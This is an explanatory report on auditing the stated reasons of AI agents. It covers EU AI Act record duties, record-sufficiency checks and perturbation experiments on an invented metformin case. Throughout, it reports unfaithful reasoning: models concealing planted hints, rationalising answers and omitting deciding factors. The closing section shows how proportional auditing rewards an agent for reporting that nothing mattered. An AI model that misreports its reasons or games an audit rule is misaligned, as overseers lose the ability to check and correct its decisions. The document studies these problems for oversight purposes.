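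B's draft has no fields for reasons, but it addresses a weakness in reconciliation. The authorization server's record of an approval can match the mail gateway's record of an email without showing that the approval came first. B calls the match "correspondence" and uses "precedence" to mean that the approval came first. Timestamps can establish precedence only if the auditor trusts both clocks. A better method is for the server to create an unpredictable single-use code when it grants approval, and for the gateway to refuse any email without one. The email then could not have gone out before the approval, even if the clocks were wrong. The code also needs to expire, or an approval from months ago would still pass.

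TRACE is also untested, as Chang and Chang leave the evaluation of a working system to future work. The Minimal Explanation Packet is untested too. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose it in *Transparency in Agentic AI* as a standard bundle of evidence from an agent's run, including a summary of the agent's plan and its tool traces.

### What Articles 12 and 86 of the EU AI Act require

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. Other articles require both the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs for at least six months.

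These purposes define the general duty in Article 12, and the wording Solozobov quotes doesn't mention justifications, rejected alternatives or confidence. An execution log without reasons could therefore satisfy much of the duty. Solozobov judges that the smallest version of the Decision Event Schema, an entry of 200 to 500 bytes with no reasons, is enough for automatic recording but not for identifying risks. Solozobov also reads the article as requiring tamper-resistant logs, but the quoted wording doesn't mention tampering. Sharif's draft describes Article 12(2) as requiring logs to conform to recognised standards, which conflicts with the text Solozobov quotes.

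Article 86 concerns explanations rather than logs. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) summarises it as giving people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the "main elements of the decision taken". This wording doesn't entitle them to the model's reasoning trace, the options it rejected or a confidence figure. If the article covered the metformin case, the hospital could explain that an agent recommended stopping the drug because of the eGFR result and the formulary rule, and that a doctor accepted the recommendation. The quoted wording would not require the hospital to test whether the rule actually led the agent to make that recommendation.

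Older documents give the wrong dates for these duties. Sharif's March 2026 draft gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act applies in full. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The high-risk duties include Article 12, but Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so the new dates don't by themselves settle when it applies.

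### Ten questions for a decision record

Neither article helps an operator decide which fields a record of reasons should have. Brandes starts from what later readers may need to do with the record: explain the decision, determine what it can be relied on for, derive it again, or challenge it. Brandes calls a record "sufficient" if someone who has only the record and the items it cites can do all four, and if what it says about the decision is true. A record can also meet the derivation requirement by explaining why nobody can repeat the decision.

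Brandes argues that such a record must answer ten questions:

1. What did someone assert, and who asserted it?
2. Why was the matter not already settled?
3. On what material did the decision rest?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Under which rule, and how did the decider apply it?
6. What status resulted, and where and for how long does it hold?
7. What does the status not establish?
8. What must stay true for the status to hold?
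9. Can someone derive the decision again, and which parts can't they repeat?
10. On what grounds can someone challenge it, and where?

Brandes argues that each of the ten questions is needed because a reader loses at least one of the four uses if a record answers only the other nine. Brandes doesn't claim that this is the only possible list.

The metformin record contains good answers to some of the questions, such as which rule the agent applied, but it omits what must stay true for the recommendation to hold. If the patient's eGFR rose to 50 next month, the reason for stopping metformin would be gone, and nothing in the record would alert the next doctor. The record also gives the patient no way to challenge the recommendation. None of the ten questions requires rejected alternatives or a confidence score. The second comes closest, since its answer can include disagreements and open questions.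 A record could therefore be sufficient in Brandes's sense without two of the five fields in the metformin example.

Brandes then separates four properties that people often confuse. Conformance means the record passes mechanical checks of its form. Adequacy means the answers are specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge. Fidelity means the record is true, and checking this requires outside evidence. Merits concern whether the decision was right. A sufficient record needs adequacy and fidelity, but the decision it describes can still be wrong.

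Fidelity here covers both accuracy and faithfulness, since the decider must have relied on the stated evidence and rule. Brandes suggests testing fidelity by comparing the record with the items it cites or with a second record from an independent party. This can check the eGFR result but, as the listener example showed, not the agent's reason.

### What validation catches

Brandes tested these distinctions on the Disposition Record Kernel, a schema from Brandes's earlier work. The first of four checks validated records against the schema. The other three, which Brandes added or extended, test whether a record has the fields its domain requires, whether 19 fields that answer the ten questions contain anything, and whether the record's parts agree with each other. For example, any evidence the rule needs must appear in the evidence list, and by default the record must be dated within 24 hours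 of the decision.

Brandes wrote three synthetic records, about a label in a dataset, the release of an image and a change in a clinical trial registry. These records yielded 164 variants, each with one defect.

| Defect | Variants | Rejected by schema validation | Rejected by at least one of the four checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required section deleted | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Field that answers a question emptied | 60 | 0 | 60 |
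| Field required in that domain deleted | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Link between fields broken | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Schema validation caught every deleted section but none of the other defects. These numbers don't measure how often validation would catch defects in practice, because Brandes chose the defects and wrote the checks to detect them. Validation would have caught a larger share if more of the defects had been deleted sections.

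Four examples are more informative, because a single accepted record is enough to show that a check can fail:

- Brandes emptied one record as far as the schema allowed. All 19 answer fields were blank, so the record named no claim, rule, scope or route of challenge, and it still passed validation. Two of the additional checks rejected it.
- The five example records supplied with the schema passed all four checks, but their answers came from a template. A dispute about a dataset label and a dispute about admitting software had the same route of challenge, word for word.
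- In a false version of the dataset record, Brandes rewrote a dissenting vote as agreement and described the decision as unanimous. It passed all four checks and also looked adequate to a reader. Comparing it with the annotation platform's own log would have exposed it.
- In the last example, a true and complete record described a wrong decision. The rule covered changes made after a clinical trial had started, but the system applied it to an earlier change. This record also passed every check, although a reader could find the error by applying the stated rule to the dates in the record.

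The false dataset record is the closest case to the auditor's problem with agents, but an agent's record can be harder to check. The dataset record's false statements were about votes, which another system had logged, whereas no other system logs an agent's reason.

### The ten questions applied to real records

Brandes used the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, to see how the questions worked on a format designed by others. The Act requires a hosting service to send users a statement of reasons when it restricts their content or account. Online platforms also submit their statements to a public database, whose schema has 35 attributes.

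By Brandes's grading, the database schema can fully record the answers to four of the ten questions: who decided, on what material, under which rule, and with what result. It can partly record what was asserted and what the restriction doesn't establish. It has no attribute for why the matter was unsettled, what must stay true, whether anyone can derive the decision again, or how to challenge it. The law requires platforms to include the route of challenge in the statement sent to the user, and Brandes examined only the public entries, so its absence there isn't necessarily a failure by the platforms.

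Brandes also examined 25 real statements, each from a different platform. All 25 identified the decision-maker and the result. Only seven fully explained how the rule applied to the item, although the schema has an attribute for this and Brandes had expected most statements to do so. In the other 18, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. Most of these restated the rule or the category, or described the process.

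The count depends on how strictly one reads the statements. Under the coding rule as written, a photograph rejected for a "Photo Quality Issue" counts as explained. Brandes also reports a stricter reading, which requires a fact about the particular item. Only one statement meets that requirement, and it concerns a browser extension removed for requesting two named permissions that it didn't use.

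Some statements had useless values in required fields, which a check for empty fields would not catch. One had "VIDE", French for "empty", in the field for the facts relied on. In another, the platform explained that its decision team didn't know the date of the content, so it had copied the date of the decision to upload the statement.

The evidence from these statements is thin. There were only 25, from a database of more than 4.7 billion, and 23 of them came from a single day. A language model graded them, a separate language-model agent reviewed the grades, and Brandes checked the result, but no independent person repeated the work. Brandes also wrote the schema, the synthetic records and the checks, and didn't test whether readers can use a sufficient record better than an ordinary one. The study shows that format checks can miss empty and false records, but it doesn't measure how common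 such records are.

### People who adjust the record

People also change what they record when they expect someone to inspect it. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners about keeping records for AI accountability. According to Brandes's summary, most respondents who saw record-keeping change their organisation described the change as positive. But some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, put events in favourable categories, or falsified entries. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

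These are practitioners' own accounts, so they show that the behaviour occurs but not how often. They still matter for the design of agent records, because a hash chain with an outside checkpoint would reveal the bulk changes but not an event that someone put in a favourable category from the start.

### Reasons given at the time

Under a central rule of US administrative law, a court reviewing a government agency's decision judges it on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. Brandes traces the rule to the Supreme Court's decision in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the Court held that review should focus on the existing record, rather than one assembled later in court. If the agency's explanation is too thin to review, the remedy is to obtain further explanation from the agency.

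In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Court restated that an agency may later elaborate on its original reason for a decision but may not provide a new one. The Court reasoned that this rule makes agencies more accountable and spares courts and litigants from chasing a "moving target". A later reason is suspect because an agency already defending its decision can choose whichever justification best survives the challenge, even if nobody had thought of it when the agency acted.

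Part of this rule carries over well to AI agents. Suppose an auditor finds that the eGFR of 28 belonged to another patient. The hospital then asks the agent about its recommendation, and the agent replies that the patient wanted fewer tablets anyway. The auditor should not accept this new reason as justification for the original recommendation. Shifting justifications are a bigger problem with a model than with an agency, because a model can produce another plausible one in seconds, as often as someone asks.

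The permission to elaborate on a decision suits AI models less well than officials. An official may remember making the decision, but a model that no longer has its earlier reasoning may only be guessing. An auditor can therefore use the model's elaboration to decide what to test, but not as evidence of what happened.

The rule helps least when a model writes the decision and the reason together. An agency's contemporaneous reason at least predates the legal challenge. But a language model generates text in sequence, so if the action field comes first, the model generates the justification from text that already includes its recommendation. Both fields may have the same timestamp, so Brandes's 24-hour check can't detect that the reason came second.

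Putting the justification first would let the written reason influence the recommendation, but it wouldn't guarantee faithfulness, because the model may have settled on stopping metformin during its hidden reasoning, before it began the form. Courts use the rule to fix which reason they will test, not to find out why the officials acted. A record made at the time of the decision shows that the agent didn't invent its reason in response to the auditor's questions, but the auditor needs a perturbation test to find out what led the agent to its decision.

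## Experiments that change the input and compare the stated reasons

Psychologists tested people's stated reasons long before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson reviewed experiments in which researchers controlled what influenced a choice and then asked people to explain it. In one, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In other experiments, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same reasons as the participants. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their own behaviour much as an observer would.

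Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing features found only in the rejected photograph. The researchers called this choice blindness.

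A perturbation test applies the same idea to an agent by comparing the input changes that alter its decision with the reasons given in its record. Agents are easier to test than people in one respect, because an auditor can repeat the same case many times with an agent that has no memory of earlier attempts.

### The metformin case over 60 runs

Suppose an auditor runs the metformin case from the start 20 times in each of three conditions. The results, like the case, are invented. The intervals show the range of underlying rates reasonably consistent with the results of each set of 20 runs.

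| Chart | Runs that recommended "stop" | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged: eGFR 28, nurse's note present | 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% |
| eGFR changed to 65, note present | 13 of 20 | 43% to 82% |
| eGFR 28, note removed | 4 of 20 | 8% to 42% |

The record gave the formulary rule as the reason for stopping. If that was the deciding reason, the agent should almost never recommend stopping at an eGFR of 65, but it did so in 13 of 20 runs, one fewer than with the unchanged chart. The true effect of the eGFR could be anything from a 32-point fall in the rate of "stop" to a 23-point rise. The stated reason implies a fall of about 70 points, far outside that range, so 20 runs are enough to cast serious doubt on it. The auditor still can't conclude that the eGFR had no influence, because reliably detecting a real difference of 5 points would take about 1,400 runs per condition.

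Removing the note cut the rate from 70% to 20%. If the note had no effect, a gap this large in either direction would appear in about four of every thousand such comparisons. The size of the effect is less certain, with an interval of 19 to 70 points. Even a 19-point effect would be a substantial influence that the record left out.

The result in the last row is also a clinical problem, because the formulary rules out metformin at an eGFR of 28, and without the note the agent failed to recommend stopping it in 16 of 20 runs. An auditor who read only the original record would have thought the agent followed the rule.

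These runs show how the agent tends to decide on this chart, but they can't establish what happened in the one run that produced the record. Since the agent sometimes recommends stopping without the note, the note may not have changed the outcome in that run. If the note never makes the agent less likely to stop, the rates suggest that it changed the outcome in about 10 of the 14 baseline runs that ended in "stop". The auditor should also read the records from the altered runs. An agent that cites the formulary at an eGFR of 28 and the patient's wishes at 65 may be choosing whichever reason fits the chart.

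### Planted hints

Early tests on language models planted an influence, as the psychologists had. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave two models multiple-choice questions with a bias added to the prompt. In one version, the prompt began with worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. Both biases drew the models towards wrong answers. The largest fall in accuracy, 36 points across 13 tasks, was for GPT-3.5 when the user suggested an answer and the prompt contained no worked examples. The models' step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the bias.

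Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested newer models that generate a long reasoning trace before answering. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as an answer attributed to a professor, and examined the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used different cues and found that R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The rate therefore depends heavily on the type of hint, so no single figure describes how faithful a model is.

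These experiments scored the reasoning trace, but an auditor usually sees only the final output, which tends to reveal less. *Lie to Me* (2026) separately searched the traces and final answers of 12 reasoning models for acknowledgements of a planted hint. On average, the models acknowledged it in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b acknowledged it in 93% of traces and in none of its answers. The keyword search could miss a paraphrase or count an irrelevant mention.

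*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of cases the model acknowledged the hint only in its trace, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither the trace nor the answer. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have missed the hint in about 67% of cases, compared with about 12% for someone who also read the traces.

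Unlike a decision record, though, a quiz answer has no field for evidence, and a model may leave out anything the question didn't ask for. A form that asks for every input that influenced the decision might elicit more. An auditor could test this by taking copies of old charts, adding a note that should carry no weight, and checking whether the note changes the agent's recommendations and appears in its records.

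Hint tests also become less useful as models improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these tests only work on models that still fall for the hint. If a model ignores every planted hint, the auditor has nothing to measure, but the model could still misreport why it made its ordinary decisions.

### Influences already present in the input

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without adding biasing cues to the prompts. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where answering Yes to both or No to both is a contradiction. Each of fifteen models answered every question ten times.

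Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, said in 198 of 200 extra runs that the Ajay River in India is not south of a salt flat in Argentina. In one of these runs, it reasoned correctly from the hemispheres. When the researchers reversed the question, it still answered No in 126 of 200 runs, and in one of these it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks plausible alone, but together they suggest the model was justifying a No answer.

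Arcuschin and colleagues counted a model's answers to two versions of a question as unfaithful if they met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to questions of that type had to lean towards Yes or No by at least 5 points, and it had to be less accurate on the version whose correct answer went against that lean. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

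Sampling noise also affects these results. When the researchers collected many more responses from eight models with low rates, an average of only 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions. They also acknowledge that the results could have another explanation, that reversing a question changes which facts the model recalls. As evidence against this explanation, they found signs of the bias in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began, but they don't claim to have established the direction of causation.

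The test in *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) is closer to an audit of records because it measures the influence of each piece of information in a question. A second language model lists the concepts in the question, such as a patient's vital signs, and writes versions of it with one concept changed or removed. The tested model answers each version 50 times. The researchers then calculate how much changing each concept shifts the answers and how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered.

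They measure the shift with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If P(y) is the rate of answer y on the original question and P′(y) the rate on the altered one, the effect is the sum over all answers of P′(y) × ln(P′(y) / P(y)). When there are several altered versions, the researchers average their effects. In the metformin case, with the answers grouped into "stop" and "anything else", removing the note has an effect of 0.53 and changing the eGFR has an effect of 0.006. If every record cites the eGFR and none cites the note, the stated reasons rank the two inputs in the opposite order from their measured effects.

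The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across concepts. It is 1 when the numbers rise together along a straight line, and negative when explanations tend to cite the less influential concepts. With only two concepts, the correlation is nearly always exactly 1 or −1, so Matton and colleagues used a statistical model to pool information across questions. On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score has a 90% interval of 0.01 to 0.59, so it could reflect almost no relationship or a fairly strong one.

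One medical question described a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused food in hospital. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment, at 0.32, but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. All of them cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A doctor reading those explanations would have had a poor understanding of which facts could change the answer.

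*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind on prompts mostly from real user conversations. The system collects 30 responses to a prompt, then a language model acting as investigator flags unexpected behaviour and tests possible causes with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

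Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as having a real effect if it changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 points, and no effect if the change is at most 15. They leave out edits that fall in between. By these cut-offs, the nurse's note only just counts as an influence on the metformin recommendation, while the eGFR does not. A full investigation costs $1 to $2, which is cheap enough for a disputed decision but expensive for every decision a busy hospital agent makes.

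The researchers also tested whether access to a model's internals helps predict the effect of an edit. A second model made predictions from the transcript alone or with one of three tools that read the target model's internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions. This suggests that an auditor with access to the internals would still need to run the experiment. The result may not hold for every kind of audit, because similar tools have found behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into models.

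### When self-explanations help to predict behaviour

An auditor can also ask the agent for a prediction that an experiment could prove wrong, such as the smallest change to the chart that would have changed its recommendation. If the agent answers that raising the eGFR above 30 would have been enough, the runs at 65 contradict it, because the recommendation stayed the same.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible so that its own answer would change, and then classified the edited version. Larger models succeeded in changing their answer more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. When models had to identify the key evidence before editing, their edits more closely matched the evidence that people had marked,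 but often failed to change the model's answer. An explanation can therefore become more convincing to a human reader while becoming a worse guide to the model. The results may not carry over to current agents, because the tasks had few possible answers and the largest models had a little over 70 billion parameters.

Mayne and colleagues make the strongest case for taking self-explanations seriously. They tested whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the model will do on a similar case. A model classifies a patient, for example, and explains its answer. Another model then predicts how the first will classify a real patient who differs in one or two features, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

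score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it gains 10 of the 30 possible percentage points, for a score of 33%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations raised accuracy on average for every model, including then-current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

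The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation worked better in all five model families, which is evidence that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. But the advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 points, and the unrelated models' explanations gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's finding about observers. Most of what makes a self-explanation useful may come from general information about how such decisions are made, which other models also have.

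Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved into the men when the two groups were swapped.

The positive and negative results are compatible because the studies measured different things. An explanation can contain useful information about most cases and still omit the factor that decided one of them. A hospital choosing between two agents may care most about how informative their explanations are on average, while an auditor investigating a harmful decision needs to know whether the explanation of that decision omitted the deciding factor. Mayne and colleagues caution that an average may not be enough where safety requires guarantees about the worst case.

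The experiments also differ in the text they scored, and that determines how well they apply to an auditor who can't read the trace.

| Experiment | What changed | Text scored |
|---|---|---|
| Turpin and colleagues | Position of the correct answer in the examples, or an answer suggested by the user | Step-by-step explanation in the response |
| Chen and colleagues | A hint | Reasoning trace |
| Chua and Evans | A cue | Reasoning trace |
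| *Lie to Me* | A hint | Trace and final answer, separately |
| *Why Models Know But Don't Say* | A misleading hint | Trace and final answer, separately |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Order of the items compared | Step-by-step reasoning |
| Matton and colleagues | One concept | Explanation in the response |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | The model's own edit | None, only whether the answer changed |
| Mayne and colleagues | One or two features | Final explanation, with a separate check on traces |

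### Experiments on the trace itself

Researchers with access to the reasoning trace can change the reasoning instead of the input. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer each time. If the answer stopped changing before the reasoning ended, the model had probably in effect decided before it wrote the remaining sentences. The paper doesn't treat this as proof of unfaithfulness.

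In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) inverted the logic of the first step in an agent's reasoning and let the agent continue from there. Khanzadeh counted a violation if the final answer stayed almost the same, on the grounds that the reasoning had not determined the answer. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics.

These rates are weak evidence that the original reasoning was unfaithful, because a careful reasoner would also reject a false premise inserted into its notes. Khanzadeh observed that the agent often noticed the contradiction in later steps and returned to its first answer. In one example, the altered step denied that humans cause climate change, and the agent still concluded that they do.

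The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It describes a set of 500 queries but reports an audit of 30 traces. Rates of 92% and 96% would require at least 35 traces in total, not counting those for mathematics. The abstract gives a rate of up to 0.77 for factual and scientific questions, which is lower than either figure in the results.

An outside auditor can't run this test on a model whose provider encrypts the trace. The same limit applies to methods that only read the reasoning, such as *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026), which has a second model judge whether the steps support the conclusion. *RAudit*'s results also depended on which model was the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to respond sensibly to criticism when GPT-4o was the judge, but a stronger judge found that Claude often gave in to pressure.

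### An audit by queries alone

An audit can find a great deal just by sending inputs and reading outputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used data from a large clinical trial to train eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke. They also made 24 flawed copies. Some underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor such as age, and others had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without being told which were flawed. Its only access was a tool that returned a model's predictions for any patients it made up.

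Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. Liu and Yang gave Astra access to the internal weights of two models, but this made almost no difference to how well it described them.

Astra's other reports were much less reliable. It reported 1,089 problems that a program could check, and 60% of them failed a test Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failures described real features that were too small to pass, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models without planted flaws. A hospital that acted on every report would spend much of its time on trivial or nonexistent problems, although Astra nearly always listed the planted flaw first.

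A simple script found all 24 flaws, but the people who wrote it knew which kinds to look for and gave it a list of known risk factors. Astra's prompt also named the same three kinds of flaw, so the experiment doesn't show how well Astra would find a kind that nobody had described.

The audited models are also much easier to test than an agent. They take 25 defined inputs and always return the same prediction for the same patient, so one query per patient is enough. A medication agent reads free text, may answer differently each time, and gives reasons that need checking too. The study supports using queries to find out what a system responds to, but it didn't test whether an agent's stated reasons match what it responds to.

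### Agents that decide in several steps

An agent may read a chart, search for a guideline and then place an order, with each step affecting the next. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows that two natural ways of measuring a step's influence can both give the wrong answer.

Mahale's example is a made-up chain of four steps. A retrieval returns 0 or 1 at random. A later tool call copies that value nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the two values. The other two steps have no connection to the outcome, and one of them comes before the retrieval.

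Suppose an auditor repeats one step, reruns everything after it, and compares the average outcome with the original run. Repeating an irrelevant step before a retrieval has exactly the same measured effect as repeating the retrieval, because the retrieval runs again in both cases and may return a different value, so the auditor can't tell which step mattered.

The alternative is to keep the random draws of all later steps the same as in the original run. The irrelevant steps then correctly have an effect of exactly zero. But the retrieval also has an effect of zero in about one run in ten, when the tool call reversed the retrieval's value. In those runs, changing the retrieval from 1 to 0 changes the tool call from 0 to 1, so the average stays at one half. A result of zero therefore doesn't prove that a step did nothing. A step that always makes the same choice also gets a zero, however important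 it is, because repeating it never changes anything.

Comparing two sets of runs, as in the metformin case, keeps the auditor from mistaking an irrelevant input for an important one, because changing an irrelevant input makes no difference on average. But the auditor learns about the agent's general tendency rather than the recorded run. Explaining that run would require the original random draws, which an outside auditor of a hosted model normally doesn't have. According to Mahale, even fixing the random seed isn't enough, because the way a provider's servers group requests can also change the output.

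Mahale hasn't tested the method on a deployed agent, and the chain was built to expose these failures. But the gap in the records is real. On Mahale's reading, the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, more than a year before the logging duties that could help support one take effect.

### What can mislead the auditor

Changing one input at a time fails when either of two inputs would have been enough on its own. Suppose the agent would stop metformin because of the eGFR alone or the note alone. Removing either one wouldn't change the recommendation, so the auditor might conclude that neither mattered. The 60 runs suggest that the eGFR alone isn't enough, because the agent usually didn't recommend stopping when the eGFR was 28 and the note was gone. A fourth condition, with an eGFR of 65 and no note, would show whether the effect of each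 input depends on the other. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because ten inputs that can each be present or absent give 1,024 charts, or 20,480 runs at 20 per chart.

An altered chart may also make no medical sense. If the auditor changes the eGFR to 65 but leaves in a specialist's letter about severe kidney disease, the agent may reasonably distrust the new result and recommend stopping. Matton and colleagues only removed information from their medical questions, because it is hard to judge what a small change to a clinical value should do. Even so, Mayne and colleagues found that applying their method to breast cancer cases produced medically inconsistent patients. Using real patients who differ in a few features avoids this problem, but a real patient with an eGFR of 65 will probably differ in other ways too, so the auditor learns only the combined effect of all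 the differences.

Removing a note also shortens the chart and takes away everything else the note said. Replacing it with an irrelevant note of similar length, such as one about the patient's preferred appointment time, controls for the change in length. If the rate of "stop" still falls to 20%, the patient's wish for fewer tablets remains a possible cause, because the replacement removes the wish too. If a note that keeps the wish but changes everything else restores the original rate, the wish is the likely cause. Some behaviour has no stable cause of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues found that trivial changes in wording could change the name of a story's main character from Sarah to Anna, and they filtered such cases out.

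*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit language models' explanations of themselves. One reason is that many treat a single output as conclusive, although the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. Repeating the runs addresses this but takes more computation. The paper also cites evidence that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers worse. An agent may therefore decide differently when it doesn't have to justify itself, so an auditor should have it fill in the same record in every rerun.

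By the time of the audit, the hospital may also have updated the chart or the formulary, and the provider may have replaced the model. Rerunning the agent on live systems could even cancel a real prescription. The auditor therefore needs a copy of the systems as they were at the time of the original run, or software that replays the tool results stored in the execution log. Replay fails if the auditor's change to the chart leads the agent to make a new request, because the log contains no result for it. The auditor then has to make up a result, which may itself affect the agent's decision.

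Even a perfect set of experiments would not establish the agent's motive. The nurse's note might change the recommendation because the agent gives weight to patients' wishes, or because it tends to agree with the last opinion it reads. An auditor can distinguish these explanations by moving the note or adding a later one that disagrees. But other explanations may predict the same recommendation on every chart tested. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly say of their own measure that consistent behaviour is necessary for faithful reasoning but doesn't prove it.

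The experiments also can't show whether the agent concealed the note's influence or rationalised its decision afterwards. The hospital can correct the record and restrict the agent in either case, but it would need other evidence to accuse the agent of deception.

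## How the choice of what to audit changes what a model reports

Perturbation tests of every factor in every record would take too many runs. At 20 runs per condition, testing ten inputs to one medication decision would take 200 runs on altered charts alone. An auditor therefore has to choose which factors to test. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2026) shows that the obvious choice, testing the factors that the agent reports as most important, can give the agent an incentive to report that nothing mattered.

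In a "verification game", an agent answers a question and gives each listed factor a number from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (decisive). The auditor tests some of the factors, and the agent's score depends on how closely its numbers match the results. The argument applies only where the score matters to the agent, such as when a training process reinforces high-scoring reports.

### Scoring a report against reruns

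The influence of a factor, written Δ, is the probability that replacing it changes the agent's answer. The auditor can't observe Δ directly, so they try n replacements and take the share that changed the answer, written D, as an estimate. If Δ is 0.5 and n is 3, then D can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so no single estimate is exactly right. Over many audits, D averages out to Δ, with this variance:

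variance of D = Δ(1 − Δ) / n

With an influence of 0.5 and three reruns, the variance is 0.25 / 3, or about 0.083. The variance is zero for a factor that always or never changes the answer, because every rerun gives the same result.

The Counterfactual Brier Score takes its name from a 1950 method of grading weather forecasts. For each tested factor, the agent loses the squared difference between its reported number p and the estimate D. A perfect score is 0, and all others are negative. The average loss on a tested factor has two parts:

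average loss = (p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ) / n

The first part is the agent's misstatement. The second is noise in the auditor's estimate, which the agent can't reduce by reporting a different number. If the auditor tests each factor with a fixed probability that doesn't depend on the report, the agent can improve its score only by shrinking the first part. That part is zero when p equals Δ, so truthful reporting is the single best strategy.

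### Why testing the reported factors backfires

Under proportional auditing with k tests, a factor's chance of being tested is k × p divided by the sum of all the numbers the agent reports, where p is the number it reports for that factor. The agent now controls how often it is penalized for noise in the tests, as well as how far it misstates the factor's influence.

Suppose two factors each have an influence of 0.5, and only one can be tested, with three reruns. A truthful agent reports 0.5 for both, so each is equally likely to be tested. Even though its report is accurate, the agent loses 0.083 on average because of noise. If it reports 0 for both, neither is tested and it loses nothing.

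| Report | Average score, proportional auditing | Average score, each factor tested with probability one half |
|---|---|---|
| Truth: 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.083 | −0.083 |
| Silence: 0 and 0 | 0 | −0.333 |

With fixed probabilities, the penalty for silence on the tested factor is 0.25 for misstatement plus 0.083 for noise, four times the penalty for the truth. Zhang and colleagues call the failure in the middle column suppression. Correcting the score for noise wouldn't fully solve suppression, because truth and silence would then both score 0 and the agent would have no reason to prefer the truth.

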